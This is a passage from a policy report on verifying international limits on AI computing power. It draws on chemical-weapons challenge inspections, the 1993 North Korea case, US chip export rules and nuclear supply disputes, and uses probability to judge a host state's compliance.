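In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that make limits on a technology harder to verify: outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and it is deeply built into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology exposes much more than they need to see. AI chips have both problems, because training and inference run on the same hardware and one data centre may serve banks, ministries and an intelligence agency.

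Governments may also decide to do without the access. Mark Daley's essay in War on the Rocks recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. A compute agreement could similarly cover only sites large enough for satellites to find.

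The host of an AI facility also has practical reasons to refuse. A floor plan would help anyone who might later attack the building, which is a real concern after the Iranian strikes in the Gulf. A network diagram would help hackers. Contracts or privacy laws may forbid the operator to open customers' records, and a visiting engineer could learn how a laboratory organises its training. A cheating host would give the same reasons, so they don't show whether the host is complying.

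### From a refusal to a finding

Daley's essay sketches an arrangement in which a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories. If they don't match, the secretariat requests managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions. The parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. The essay doesn't specify the steps between the request and the consequences.

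The relying party should first ask for a written reason, within a day, that says whether the host objects to the place, the date, the people or the kind of information. The parties can resolve an objection that is only to one inspector's nationality the same day, but if the host won't give any reason, the relying party can conclude that no offer will help.

The next step is an offer that meets the stated reason.

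| The host's reason | Managed access that would meet it | What inspectors still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Military work in the same hall | Cover screens and equipment; inspectors pick racks at random and read only serial numbers | What the chips ran before the visit |
| Customers' data or trade secrets | Logs and checkpoints go to a shared data centre that releases only a yes or no | Anything beyond the agreed question |
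| Distrust of one inspector | Another inspector from a list both sides have approved | Nothing, if the replacement is as skilled |
| Fear of an attack on the building | An escort, a fixed route and no phones or positioning devices | Rooms off the route |
| Damage or danger at the site | Inspectors seal the doors and watch the power supply until repairs end | The chips behind the doors |

If the host rejects an offer that meets its stated objection, the relying party learns more from that refusal than from the first.

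The parties then need a deadline shorter than the breakout time. This is difficult because managed access takes days to negotiate, and 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. The solution is to make the host's time to negotiate depend on what its chips are doing. A host could have a week to discuss the terms if the chips at the disputed site stop, or if inspectors slow the links between them so that the site can keep serving users. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, halting 100,000 chips for five days would cost $24 million, which would annoy an honest host but not ruin it. The party that requested the visit could cover this cost if inspectors find nothing, which would also discourage requests made to cause trouble.

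When the deadline passes, an agreed presumption takes effect. The mildest useful presumption is that the site's declaration is unverified, which lets the relying party count all the site's chips as available for forbidden work. This is easier to defend than a finding that the host has cheated, because the declaration is unverified whatever the host's motive. The presumption should apply without a vote, because under the consensus rule in the model treaty by Scher and colleagues, the host could block it as well as the visit.

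The penalties then escalate in a published order, from more checks at the host's other sites, to a delay in the next shipment, to suspension of the other side's own limits. The host should be able to stop the escalation at any point by letting inspectors in, because otherwise it has no reason to change its mind after the first penalty.

### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already contains most of these steps. Article IX lets any member ask for an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, to clear up a possible breach. The inspected state can't refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. If members disagree or don't vote, the inspection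 goes ahead, which is the reverse of the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Two rival states can't use such a vote, since neither could outvote the other, but they could agree that inspections go ahead by default.

Under the treaty's verification annex, the state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches its border. It can propose and negotiate a different perimeter, but it must let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of arrival. With the shortest notice and the longest delay, the team enters five days after the state is notified. Meanwhile, the state has to log vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors can watch the exits once they arrive there.

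Once inspectors are inside, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. The annex thus puts the burden on the state that holds the secret, which knows best what other evidence it could show.

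Chemical evidence also lasts longer than evidence of computing. Traces of nerve agent can persist in soil and on equipment for weeks, while a host can delete a training run's checkpoints in minutes without moving anything off the site. A five-day delay is acceptable for a compute agreement only if the relying party already holds evidence the host can't alter, such as hashes of the site's traffic or power readings stored elsewhere.

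No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades. Governments haven't explained why in any detail, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a public accusation of a treaty breach, and the accuser may have to expose an intelligence source to justify it. If the inspectors find nothing after a five-day wait, the suspected state can claim it has been cleared. It may also respond with a request of its own. Members have gentler options, because the treaty also lets them demand a written clarification, which is due within ten days. When Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, it asked the treaty's inspectorate to confirm what the substance was, and did not ask for an inspection in Russia.

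The right to request an inspection may be useful even though no one has used it, because a state that fears an inspection may comply and leave no record of having considered cheating. But an unused procedure gets harder to use, since the first request will look like a crisis. A compute agreement can avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that need no accusation. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed 18 a year. A quota doesn't prevent refusals, though. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, and the United States declared it in non-compliance the following January. Washington later withheld some of its own treaty data in return, but neither side regained its inspections.

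### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. Two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex appeared to hold waste that would show how much plutonium the country had made. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea answered that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

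The agency's standard safeguards agreement allows its governing board to go to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, even without proof that material is missing. The board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the procedure began, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Council.

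No agreed measures remained after that. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect and spent the next 16 months negotiating. In October 1994 it signed a deal with the United States, which promised fuel oil and two new power reactors if North Korea froze its existing reactors. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the construction was complete, and construction never got that far. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

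The 1994 deal is defensible because it kept the known plutonium facilities frozen for eight years, which was arguably worth more than knowing what had happened before 1992. But a host that studied the case would learn that refusing an inspection can improve its bargaining position. The presumption worked as written. The process failed at the next stage, when the board had to refer the matter to governments that had never agreed on a penalty.

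North Korea's announcement also shows how a right to withdraw weakens a duty to admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and in that time 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute agreement could keep its duties in force for any inspection requested before the notice. It could also require that, after a host withdraws, the chips it received under the agreement remain subject to checks.

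### How US export rules treat an unanswered question

American export officials face the same problem on a smaller scale. They carry out end-use checks, visits to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and the buyer is using it as promised. Foreign governments sometimes block these visits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department adopted a two-step policy for such cases. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, the department begins moving the company onto its Unverified List, which takes away licence exceptions and adds paperwork to each sale. If the government blocks it for another 60 days, the department starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, after which exporters need licences that they often can't get.

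When a government refuses a check, the company bears the consequences. This seems unfair to a firm that would welcome the visit, but it means that some domestic companies want their government to allow it. By December 2022, about two dozen Chinese companies had come off the Unverified List after checks went ahead, while nine Russian ones had moved to the Entity List. The difference may be due to leverage, since Chinese firms still had American trade to lose, while Russia was already under severe sanctions for invading Ukraine.

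The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips works faster because it requires suppliers to check before the sale. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the limit of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) for companies from China or another listed country. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The supplier must ask about the data centre's customers, in particular whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the answers.

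If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule treats this as a "red flag". A supplier that goes ahead without resolving it is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The lack of an answer is therefore enough to make an ordinary sale require a licence, even if nobody has found a Chinese customer, and a supplier that ships without a licence risks breaking the law.

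Inability counts the same as unwillingness. This is harsh on an operator with bad records, but it gives every operator a reason to keep good ones. A compute agreement could likewise treat a host that can't produce a log the same as one that won't. Officials would need an exception for real accidents, such as a fire or a missile strike, and the managed access table above shows one form this could take.

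The rule also covers some of the ways to evade it while answering truthfully. It counts the combined capacity of "linked" data centres that share work. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also applies to customers outside the listed countries that train or supply models for companies inside them. But someone could still evade the rule by renting just under the limit from several unconnected operators. At the speed assumed for the breakout times, each rental could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, so the threshold would be too high to support the strictest of the draft treaties.

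The presumption applies to the seller, who wants to make the sale and sees only documents, not the machines. The rule also depends on governments letting their companies answer, so the 2022 policy fits better when a government forbids a company to talk.

Singapore did allow checks in the case of Megaspeed, the cloud company whose missing chips came up in the search for undeclared sites. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US Commerce agents and Singaporean police made on-site checks and interviewed the businesswoman Alice Huang. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and US agencies were still investigating in November 2026. Even when a host cooperates, inspectors may need years to work out where the chips went.

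The last column of the table below shows how much computation a host could do during each procedure if it kept 100,000 H100s running throughout.

| Rule | Who asks | Time allowed | What a refusal means | FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | 5 days to get inside | The Council judges; no automatic finding | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| IAEA special inspection, as applied in 1993 | The agency's director general | 51 days to a finding | The agency can't verify that nothing is missing | 1.8 × 10^26 |
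| US policy of October 2022 | US export officials | 120 days before the last step begins | The company loses easy access to US goods, then most access | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| US rule of November 2026 | The supplier | None; the sale waits | The supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use | None on the new chips |

Only the last rule makes the refusing party wait, which is possible because the supplier still has the chips. A relying party that wants the same effect for installed chips has to obtain the pause described earlier.

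### When the supplier holds back

The host may also have accepted inspections, or given up building its own chips, in return for a promise of supply. Nuclear history has three well-documented cases in which the supplier, or the state where the plant was located, did not provide what it had promised.

#### Britain and the American bomb, 1946

Britain merged its atomic research with the larger American project during the Second World War. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 set the terms, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. In August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapons data with other countries, including Britain. The wartime agreements were secret, and most members of Congress who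 voted for the Act had never heard of them. American officials couldn't find their copy of the Hyde Park paper.

In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Several of the scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed theirs. Britain also controlled a share of the uranium ore that the Americans needed, and in 1948 it gave up much of that ore, along with its say over the use of American bombs, in return for limited technical information. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, but full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could make a hydrogen bomb by itself.

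#### India's reactors at Tarapur

The United States agreed in 1963 to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. India agreed to use only American uranium in the reactors and to accept safeguards at both. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1978, Congress passed a law that prohibited nuclear exports to most countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. Washington regarded the law as a legitimate response to the test, but India said it had kept its side of the contract and regarded the added condition as a breach.

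The dispute lasted four years. In 1980, the US nuclear regulator refused to license two shipments, President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by two votes. India argued that if the fuel stopped, its own obligations would end, including the limits on extracting plutonium from the used American fuel. In 1982, the two governments agreed that France would supply the uranium instead and the safeguards would continue. When France later adopted the same condition as the United States, India bought from China and then Russia. It also built most of its other reactors to run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

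#### Iran's share of Eurodif

Several European countries jointly owned Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in southern France. Under the Shah, Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant in 1975 and took an indirect 10% share, with the right to buy a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. Eurodif claimed damages for the cancelled orders, and a French court froze the money. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. Under a final settlement in 1991, France repaid about $1.6 billion including interest. Iran kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

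French officials could fairly reply that Iran had broken the contract first. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a foreign partner can't be trusted with their fuel. Iran later told the IAEA that its secret work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, began in 1985, in the middle of the dispute. Iran was also at war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons and seeking nuclear ones, so the refusal was at most one of several reasons for that work.

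#### What the refusals cost the refusers

Britain and Iran began building for themselves, while India found other sellers. In each case the refusing state lost influence over the party it had refused. The Americans had no say over the British bomb, and France couldn't monitor Iranian centrifuges it didn't know about. The outcome was better when France took over as supplier at Tarapur, because the safeguards stayed in place. For a party relying on a compute agreement, the important lesson is that inspections should continue even if a supplier withdraws.

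A supplier's refusal hurts the host more slowly with chips than with uranium, because installed chips keep running while a reactor needs new fuel every year or two. This advantage disappears for anything that must be supplied continuously, such as software permits that expire every week or computing time at a facility in another country. A partner in a joint data centre could lose all access on the day the host state cuts its connection. Like Iran, it would then be an owner on paper with no access to the output.

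### Terms that make a refusal less damaging

The simplest protection is a closed list of grounds on which the supplier may withhold something, and a duty to name one in writing by a fixed date. Missing the date would count against the supplier, as silence counts against the data centre under the November rule. The list would include a finding of non-compliance but leave out trade disputes, investment quarrels and changes of government. Commercial contracts are likely to add grounds for cutting off service. Katten advises data-centre owners and lenders to ban use by companies from the listed countries and to reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A customer who accepts these terms should ask for notice, a stated reason and time to correct the fault before the machines are switched off.

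#### Reserves

A reserve gives the host time to find a replacement. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose supply fails for political reasons. A state can draw on this reserve only if it has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and the agency has no unresolved finding against it, so a state that lost its supply through cheating cannot use it.

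A chip reserve needs more care, because spare chips can train a forbidden model. It should roughly equal the number of chips lost each year times the years needed to find another source. A host that has 200,000 H100s, loses 10% a year and needs 18 months to find one would want 30,000 spares. Those alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a day, and if the host added them to its working fleet, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 124 days instead of 143. The reserve should therefore be kept under seal in a neutral country, which would release replacements one for one as inspectors confirm that old chips have failed. Power supplies, cables and network parts carry no such risk, so the host can store as many as it likes.

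#### Second suppliers

India applied what it had learned at Tarapur in its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States. The United States undertook to support an Indian reserve of fuel for the lifetime of India's reactors. If supply failed anyway, the two governments would together call on friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it. However, President Bush told Congress that these were political commitments and that the agreement didn't make them legally binding.

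A second chip supplier helps only if the first supplier's government can't stop it. National Law Review notes that the November rule kept the worldwide control on advanced chips that other countries produce with American technology. A host that bought half its chips from an American company and half from a Korean one could therefore lose both through one decision in Washington. China is the alternative outside American control, but a US supplier would probably demand that the site exclude China. A more realistic second source is a third country that already holds chips and has promised to rent out computing time during a dispute, provided the first supplier's government has agreed in advance not to interfere.

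#### Arbitration and money

Arbitration gives the refused party a ruling from a third party, but it can come too late. The Eurodif dispute lasted about 12 years from the Iranian revolution to the settlement, and chips delivered after such a delay would be obsolete. A clause on interim orders is more useful because it lets an arbitrator order within days that deliveries, permits or access to a shared facility continue until the final ruling, unless inspectors have reported a breach. Microsoft and G42 have agreed to arbitrate in London, but their agreement binds only the two companies. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop, Microsoft would probably argue that it had no choice, and the arbitrators couldn't make the government reverse the order.

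A remedy against a government has to be something it has already handed over. For example, a French court could freeze Iran's money because it was in France. If each side deposits money with a bank in a third country, with instructions to pay on an arbitrator's order, neither has to collect from the other's treasury. The deposit won't replace a fleet of chips, but it gives the supplier's finance ministry a reason to object when another department wants to withhold them.

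#### Laws and separate duties

In 1946 Congress undid a promise it didn't know about, and in 1978 it added a condition to one it knew about. A supplier's government can reduce the risk of the first by publishing its commitment and having the legislature approve it. No legislature can bind its successors completely, but the agreement can provide that a later law that undoes or restricts the promise triggers the compensation and opens the reserve. The weakest promises rest on an agency's regulation, as G42's exemption from chip licensing does.

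The parties should also separate the duties that depend on supply from those that don't. The Tarapur dispute posed the greatest risk of plutonium proliferation when India claimed that a fuel cutoff would release it from its own undertakings. A host that doesn't receive its chips could get the reserve, the deposit and the right to buy elsewhere, while the cap on training runs and the inspectors' access stay in force. A host may reasonably object that it would then be keeping its side of a bargain that the supplier has broken. The compensation therefore has to be large and quick enough that staying in the agreement is still worth more to the host than leaving.

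## Judging whether the host complies and will go on complying

After a year of monitoring, a relying party has chip counts, power readings, reruns, satellite images and perhaps one or two refusals by the host. No single item proves that the host is complying, but each makes cheating look more or less likely. The relying party can use elementary probability to combine them consistently, but it has to keep in mind that many of the probabilities are its own guesses.

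### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before any inspection the relying party sees a 20% chance that the host is cheating. It uses a check that catches a cheating host 70% of the time and, for now, never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such hosts, about 200 cheat, and the check catches 140 of them. The other 60 pass, as do all 800 honest hosts. Of the 860 that pass, 60 are cheating, or about 7%. In symbols, if c is the chance of cheating before the check and d the share of cheats that the check catches, a clean result changes the chance to

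c(1 − d) ÷ (c(1 − d) + 1 − c)

Each further independent check catches 70% of the remaining cheats. After three checks, 5.4 of the 200 cheats remain undetected, so the chance that a host with three clean results is cheating is 5.4 ÷ 805.4, or about 0.7%.

The 20% is invented, because no state has yet been subject to a compute limit. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, which Mauricio Baker reviews in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In each of the three main categories of treaty, the strongest widely used monitoring system has had no known major failure and has detected every known attempt at a serious violation, though there were at most a few such attempts. A relying party could take this as a reason to start below 20% under a well-monitored agreement, but the record leaves out any violations that stayed secret.

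### Checks that can fail together

Suppose the three checks are a chip register, a power log and a workload log, and the host produces all three on its own computers. A host that can falsify one of them can probably falsify the others, so it passes either every check or none. The second and third clean results then add no evidence, and the chance of cheating stays near 7%.

Most real sets of checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose a cheating host has a 10% chance of having corrupted the source that all the checks rely on, in which case it passes them all. Otherwise the checks work independently, and each still catches 70% of cheats overall. Three clean results then leave a 2.7% chance that the host is cheating, and a hundred would leave 2.4%, because more checks can't remove the chance that the host has corrupted their shared source.

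| Chance of cheating at the start | After one clean check | After three with a 10% chance of a corrupted source | After three independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 23% | 10% | 2.6% |

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence an assessor can gain in a reactor's protection system when its tests may not be independent. Under some prior beliefs, confidence stays the same however many tests the system passes. The formula for that constant confidence has the same form as the one for a single clean check, and with the host's numbers it gives 93% confidence that the host is complying, or a 7% chance that it is cheating.

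A clean check also doesn't lower the chance that the host is cheating somewhere the check doesn't cover. If the 20% consists of a 12% chance that the host is cheating at its declared sites and an 8% chance that it is cheating at a hidden one, three independent clean results at the declared sites almost eliminate the 12% but don't reduce the 8%. The overall chance is then about 9.4%, far above the 0.7% in the simple calculation. The relying party can reduce it only with evidence about hidden sites, such as chip accounting, satellite images or informants. It should therefore list the ways the host could cheat and assess its evidence against each, rather than adding up clean results.

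Analysts can combine many pieces of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertain facts depend on which others. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies these networks to arms-control inspections. Diplomats may understand the diagrams, but data for setting the probabilities, or even for deciding which facts to connect, are hard to find. A relying party should therefore repeat the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic guesses. The guesses matter little if both lead to the same decision; otherwise, the party knows which number to investigate next.

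### False alarms

Checks sometimes raise false alarms about honest hosts, because meters drift and clerks mistype serial numbers. If a host has 200 declared sites and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a year, the relying party should expect about four false alarms a year. An honest host has a 98% chance of at least one alarm, and a host that is cheating at one of its sites has a 99.5% chance, so the occurrence of an alarm during the year is almost no evidence of cheating.

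An alarm at a particular site is stronger evidence, though weaker than it seems. If there is a 20% chance that the host is cheating, and it would cheat at only one of its 200 sites, the chance that it is cheating at any given site is 0.1%. An alarm there raises that to about 3%. A second alarm from an independent check raises it to 55%, and a third to 98%.

The sensible response to a first alarm is therefore a second test that uses a different method, since a faulty meter would probably raise the same alarm twice. If the second test also has a 2% false-alarm rate, an honest host with 200 sites will have a site fail both about once every 12 years. But a cheating site has only a 49% chance of failing both. A more thorough second test that catches 95% of cheating sites would raise that chance to about 67%.

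The parties should agree on these error rates before the first alarm. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues explain in *IAEA Safeguards* that before 1991 the IAEA tied its inspections to four numbers: the amount of material that mattered, the time within which the agency should notice its loss, and the chances of detecting a loss and of raising a false alarm. A compute agreement needs counterparts to all four. The first two could be the number of missing chips that would make a forbidden run possible and the host's breakout time. Without an agreed false-alarm rate, the host could dismiss every alarm as an error, and the relying party could treat false alarms as breaches.

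### What a refusal adds

A refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheating hosts refuse more often than honest ones. Suppose 60% of cheating hosts would refuse inspectors access to a disputed site, and the relying party again starts with a 20% estimate that the host is cheating. Its updated estimate depends mostly on what share of honest hosts would also refuse.

| Share of honest hosts that would refuse | Chance of cheating after a refusal |
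|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% |

In the last row, the refusal does not change the judgment of whether the host is complying. Many governments misjudged Iraq partly because they underestimated how readily a state without weapons stockpiles would obstruct inspectors.

Nobody has measured how often honest hosts refuse inspections of AI facilities. A government could get a rough idea by asking its own military and intelligence agencies how often they would refuse the same inspections. It could also look at how often the host refuses visits to sites that other evidence has already cleared.

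A second refusal is stronger evidence of cheating than the first if the relying party has offered managed access in between. In the third row, the chance that the host is cheating is 27% after the first refusal. If 5% of honest hosts and 50% of cheating ones would reject terms that meet their objection, a second refusal raises that chance to 79% by the same calculation.

A refusal also means the relying party gets no new clean results, and old results become less informative over time. Suppose a complying host has a 1% chance each month of starting to cheat. If three independent checks had lowered the relying party's estimate of the probability that the host is cheating to 0.7%, a year without access would raise it to about 12%, even if the host had an excellent reason to refuse.

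### How the IAEA judges a whole state

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and has had to work out how to combine many kinds of evidence into one conclusion about each state. Until 1991 it mostly checked the material and facilities that states had declared. Then it emerged that Iraq had a nuclear programme at undeclared sites. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the agency acknowledged in its statement for 1991 that it could miss breaches, particularly at such sites. It has since moved towards evaluating each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

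The evaluation starts with the routes a state could take to get material for a bomb. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium at a hidden facility. The agency aims to detect each step, using inspections at the declared sites and environmental samples or published research to look for the hidden ones. Under a compute limit, the host might take an equivalent route by reporting working chips as broken, using them to train a model in a small undeclared building, and taking the finished model out on a drive.

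The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) stresses that this analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to take any route. The agency then adapts its inspections to the state, using a closed list of six factors:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
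- the quality of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the agency can use particular methods there, such as remote monitoring
- how well the state and the agency cooperate
- the agency's experience in the state

The agency judges cooperation by whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and whether the state answers questions about discrepancies.

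The International Atomic Energy Agency gets its evidence from the state being checked, from its own inspections and analysis, and from other sources such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. States send it about 700,000 entries on nuclear material a year. Tips make up a very small part of the agency's information, and it has found some accurate and others not credible. When it follows up a tip, it always starts by contacting the state concerned.

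A group of specialists led by a country officer evaluates each state. Their report goes to a division director and then to a departmental committee, which advises the director general on the conclusion. The director general reports to the governing board. To reach a conclusion, the agency must have done enough inspections, examined all the relevant information and dealt with every anomaly it found.

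The IAEA's conclusions about compliance vary in strength. It reported that in 2024, 137 states had accepted its widest form of routine access. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could reach a conclusion only about the material they had declared. It says it can no longer draw any conclusion for states with little nuclear material that are still under an outdated agreement that allows little checking. Inspectors under a compute agreement could grade their conclusions the same way, certifying the declared chips while stating that they have no conclusion about hidden ones.

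The method has weaknesses that a compute agreement would share. The vast majority of the information comes from the state itself or from the agency's work inside it, so several pieces of reassuring evidence may depend on the same host. The agency reduces this problem by taking its own measurements and comparing them with the state's accounts. In 2012, some governments feared that evaluating states as a whole would lead to politically biased conclusions, and the agency's members took until 2015 to agree on a resolution that tied the approach strictly to existing agreements. Hibbs and colleagues, whose paper came out of a Russian-American expert dialogue, want the agency to explain more about how its specialists avoid bias and how it measures its success at finding undeclared activity, which is the hardest part of its work to assess.

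### The agency's tools applied to AI

Christina Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needs several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. She gives three examples an overall rating.

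| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A database that collects and tags published information twice a day | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreement requires | Extra reports by developers on compute use, audits and safety tests | Medium, because it depends on companies' willingness |
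| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand it |

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool soon, not how well it would catch a state that cheats. For a compute limit, ranking the tools by how well they catch cheating would nearly reverse the order. The hardware list is the starting point for a chip count, while a database of published information would rarely reveal a small site that a government was hiding.

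More usefully, Krawec attributes much of the agency's success to comparing what states report with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish. This fits the earlier calculation, since a host that falsifies its own records can't easily change a foreign factory's sales ledger to match. But her AI examples mostly involve developers reporting on themselves, so they don't cover a state that controls both the developer and its regulator.

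### Signs of what the host will do next

A finding about whether the host is complying can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so the relying party also needs some idea of how the host will behave. The table lists six signs worth tracking. The evidence that any of them predicts behavior is thin, because it comes from a few nuclear cases and no compute agreements.

| Sign | Why it might matter | Innocent explanation | Evidence |
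|---|---|---|---|
| National law stops binding the operators, or limits inspections | Operators obey their own government first | A reaction to an attack or a quarrel | Iran put conditions on inspections by law in 2025, and access was still incomplete that November |
| Breaches of other agreements | The same officials may treat this one the same way | The stakes were different | Mixed: Russia admitted New START inspectors for years before barring them |
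| More chips made at home | The host loses less if a supplier cuts it off | Commercial ambition, or an unreliable supplier | None for chips; Britain and Iran built their own nuclear supply after partners refused them |
| Unexplained purchases | They could equip a hidden site | Poor records, or resale | The IAEA gets about 150 reports a year of refused nuclear purchases, but gives no figure for how many preceded a breach |
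| Less access for inspectors | The host may have something to hide | War damage or fear of spying | North Korea announced its withdrawal a month after refusing an inspection; in Iran access fell after an attack |
| Shorter breakout time | Cheating becomes quicker and harder to stop | Ordinary growth | Theory and models only |

A law that requires operators to report chips and admit inspectors is a good sign only if officials enforce it. In the early years of China's 2013 clean-air plan, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. The relying party should ask whether the host has ever punished one of its own companies for a false report. If it never has, its companies may be reporting honestly, or its regulator may not be checking.

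A shorter breakout time is easy to observe but can be mistaken for a violation. A host with 100,000 chips needs about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If each year its fleet grows by 40% and better algorithms cut the necessary compute to a third, it could train an equally capable model in about 69 days after one year and 16 days after two. Neither change would break a rule, but the relying party would have less time to react.

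It is unclear whether more states would cheat if cheating became easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI might help states to hide nuclear weapons programmes. One version assumes, without testing it, that two or three more states would secretly try to build a bomb once detection fell behind. In the scenario with the most powerful AI, this assumption more than tripled the measure of risk, giving a 76% chance of undetected proliferation within ten years. In the scenario with limited AI, it made no difference.

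Signs this weak can't support a finding against the host, but they can guide how often inspectors visit. If the host has a 1% chance each month of starting to cheat, and a monthly check catches 70% of cheats, the chance that it is cheating after each clean result settles at about 0.4%. If growing home production and unexplained purchases lead the relying party to raise its estimate of the monthly chance to 3%, the chance after a clean result settles at about 1.3% with monthly checks and about 4% with quarterly ones. More frequent visits make up for much of the relying party's uncertainty about the host's intentions, and an honest host loses little from them.

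### Who decides and how sure they must be

Existing work on verification mostly stops before this point. Koopmanschap and Barten write that their analysis ends when someone detects a violation. They don't cover what the response would be, who would trigger it, how the parties would settle disputes, or how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the agreement properly at home.

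That second gap matters because a state will normally police its own companies and report the results. The relying party could recheck a random sample of what the host's regulator has approved, as it does with declared training runs. The IAEA similarly uses the findings of a state's accounting system but keeps the right to make its own measurements.

The people who establish the facts should not choose the penalty. At the IAEA, staff report their findings and a board of member states decides what to do. Under a compute agreement between two rivals, a joint team of inspectors could establish the facts and sign a record of what they asked for, what the host offered and what they saw. If the inspectors disagreed about what the record meant, each side would attach its own interpretation. The two governments would then use the record to judge compliance separately, since neither would accept the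 other's verdict on its own conduct.

The team needs at least three possible findings: no sign of a breach, a breach, and an inability to verify. The IAEA relied on the third with North Korea in 1993. Its director general later did the same with Iran, which did not require him to show that Iran was building a weapon. He told the board that he could give no assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open questions.

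How sure the relying party must be depends on what it plans to do. If C is the cost of taking a step against an honest host and B is the benefit of taking it against a cheating one, the step is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above

C ÷ (C + B)

The costs and benefits below are invented.

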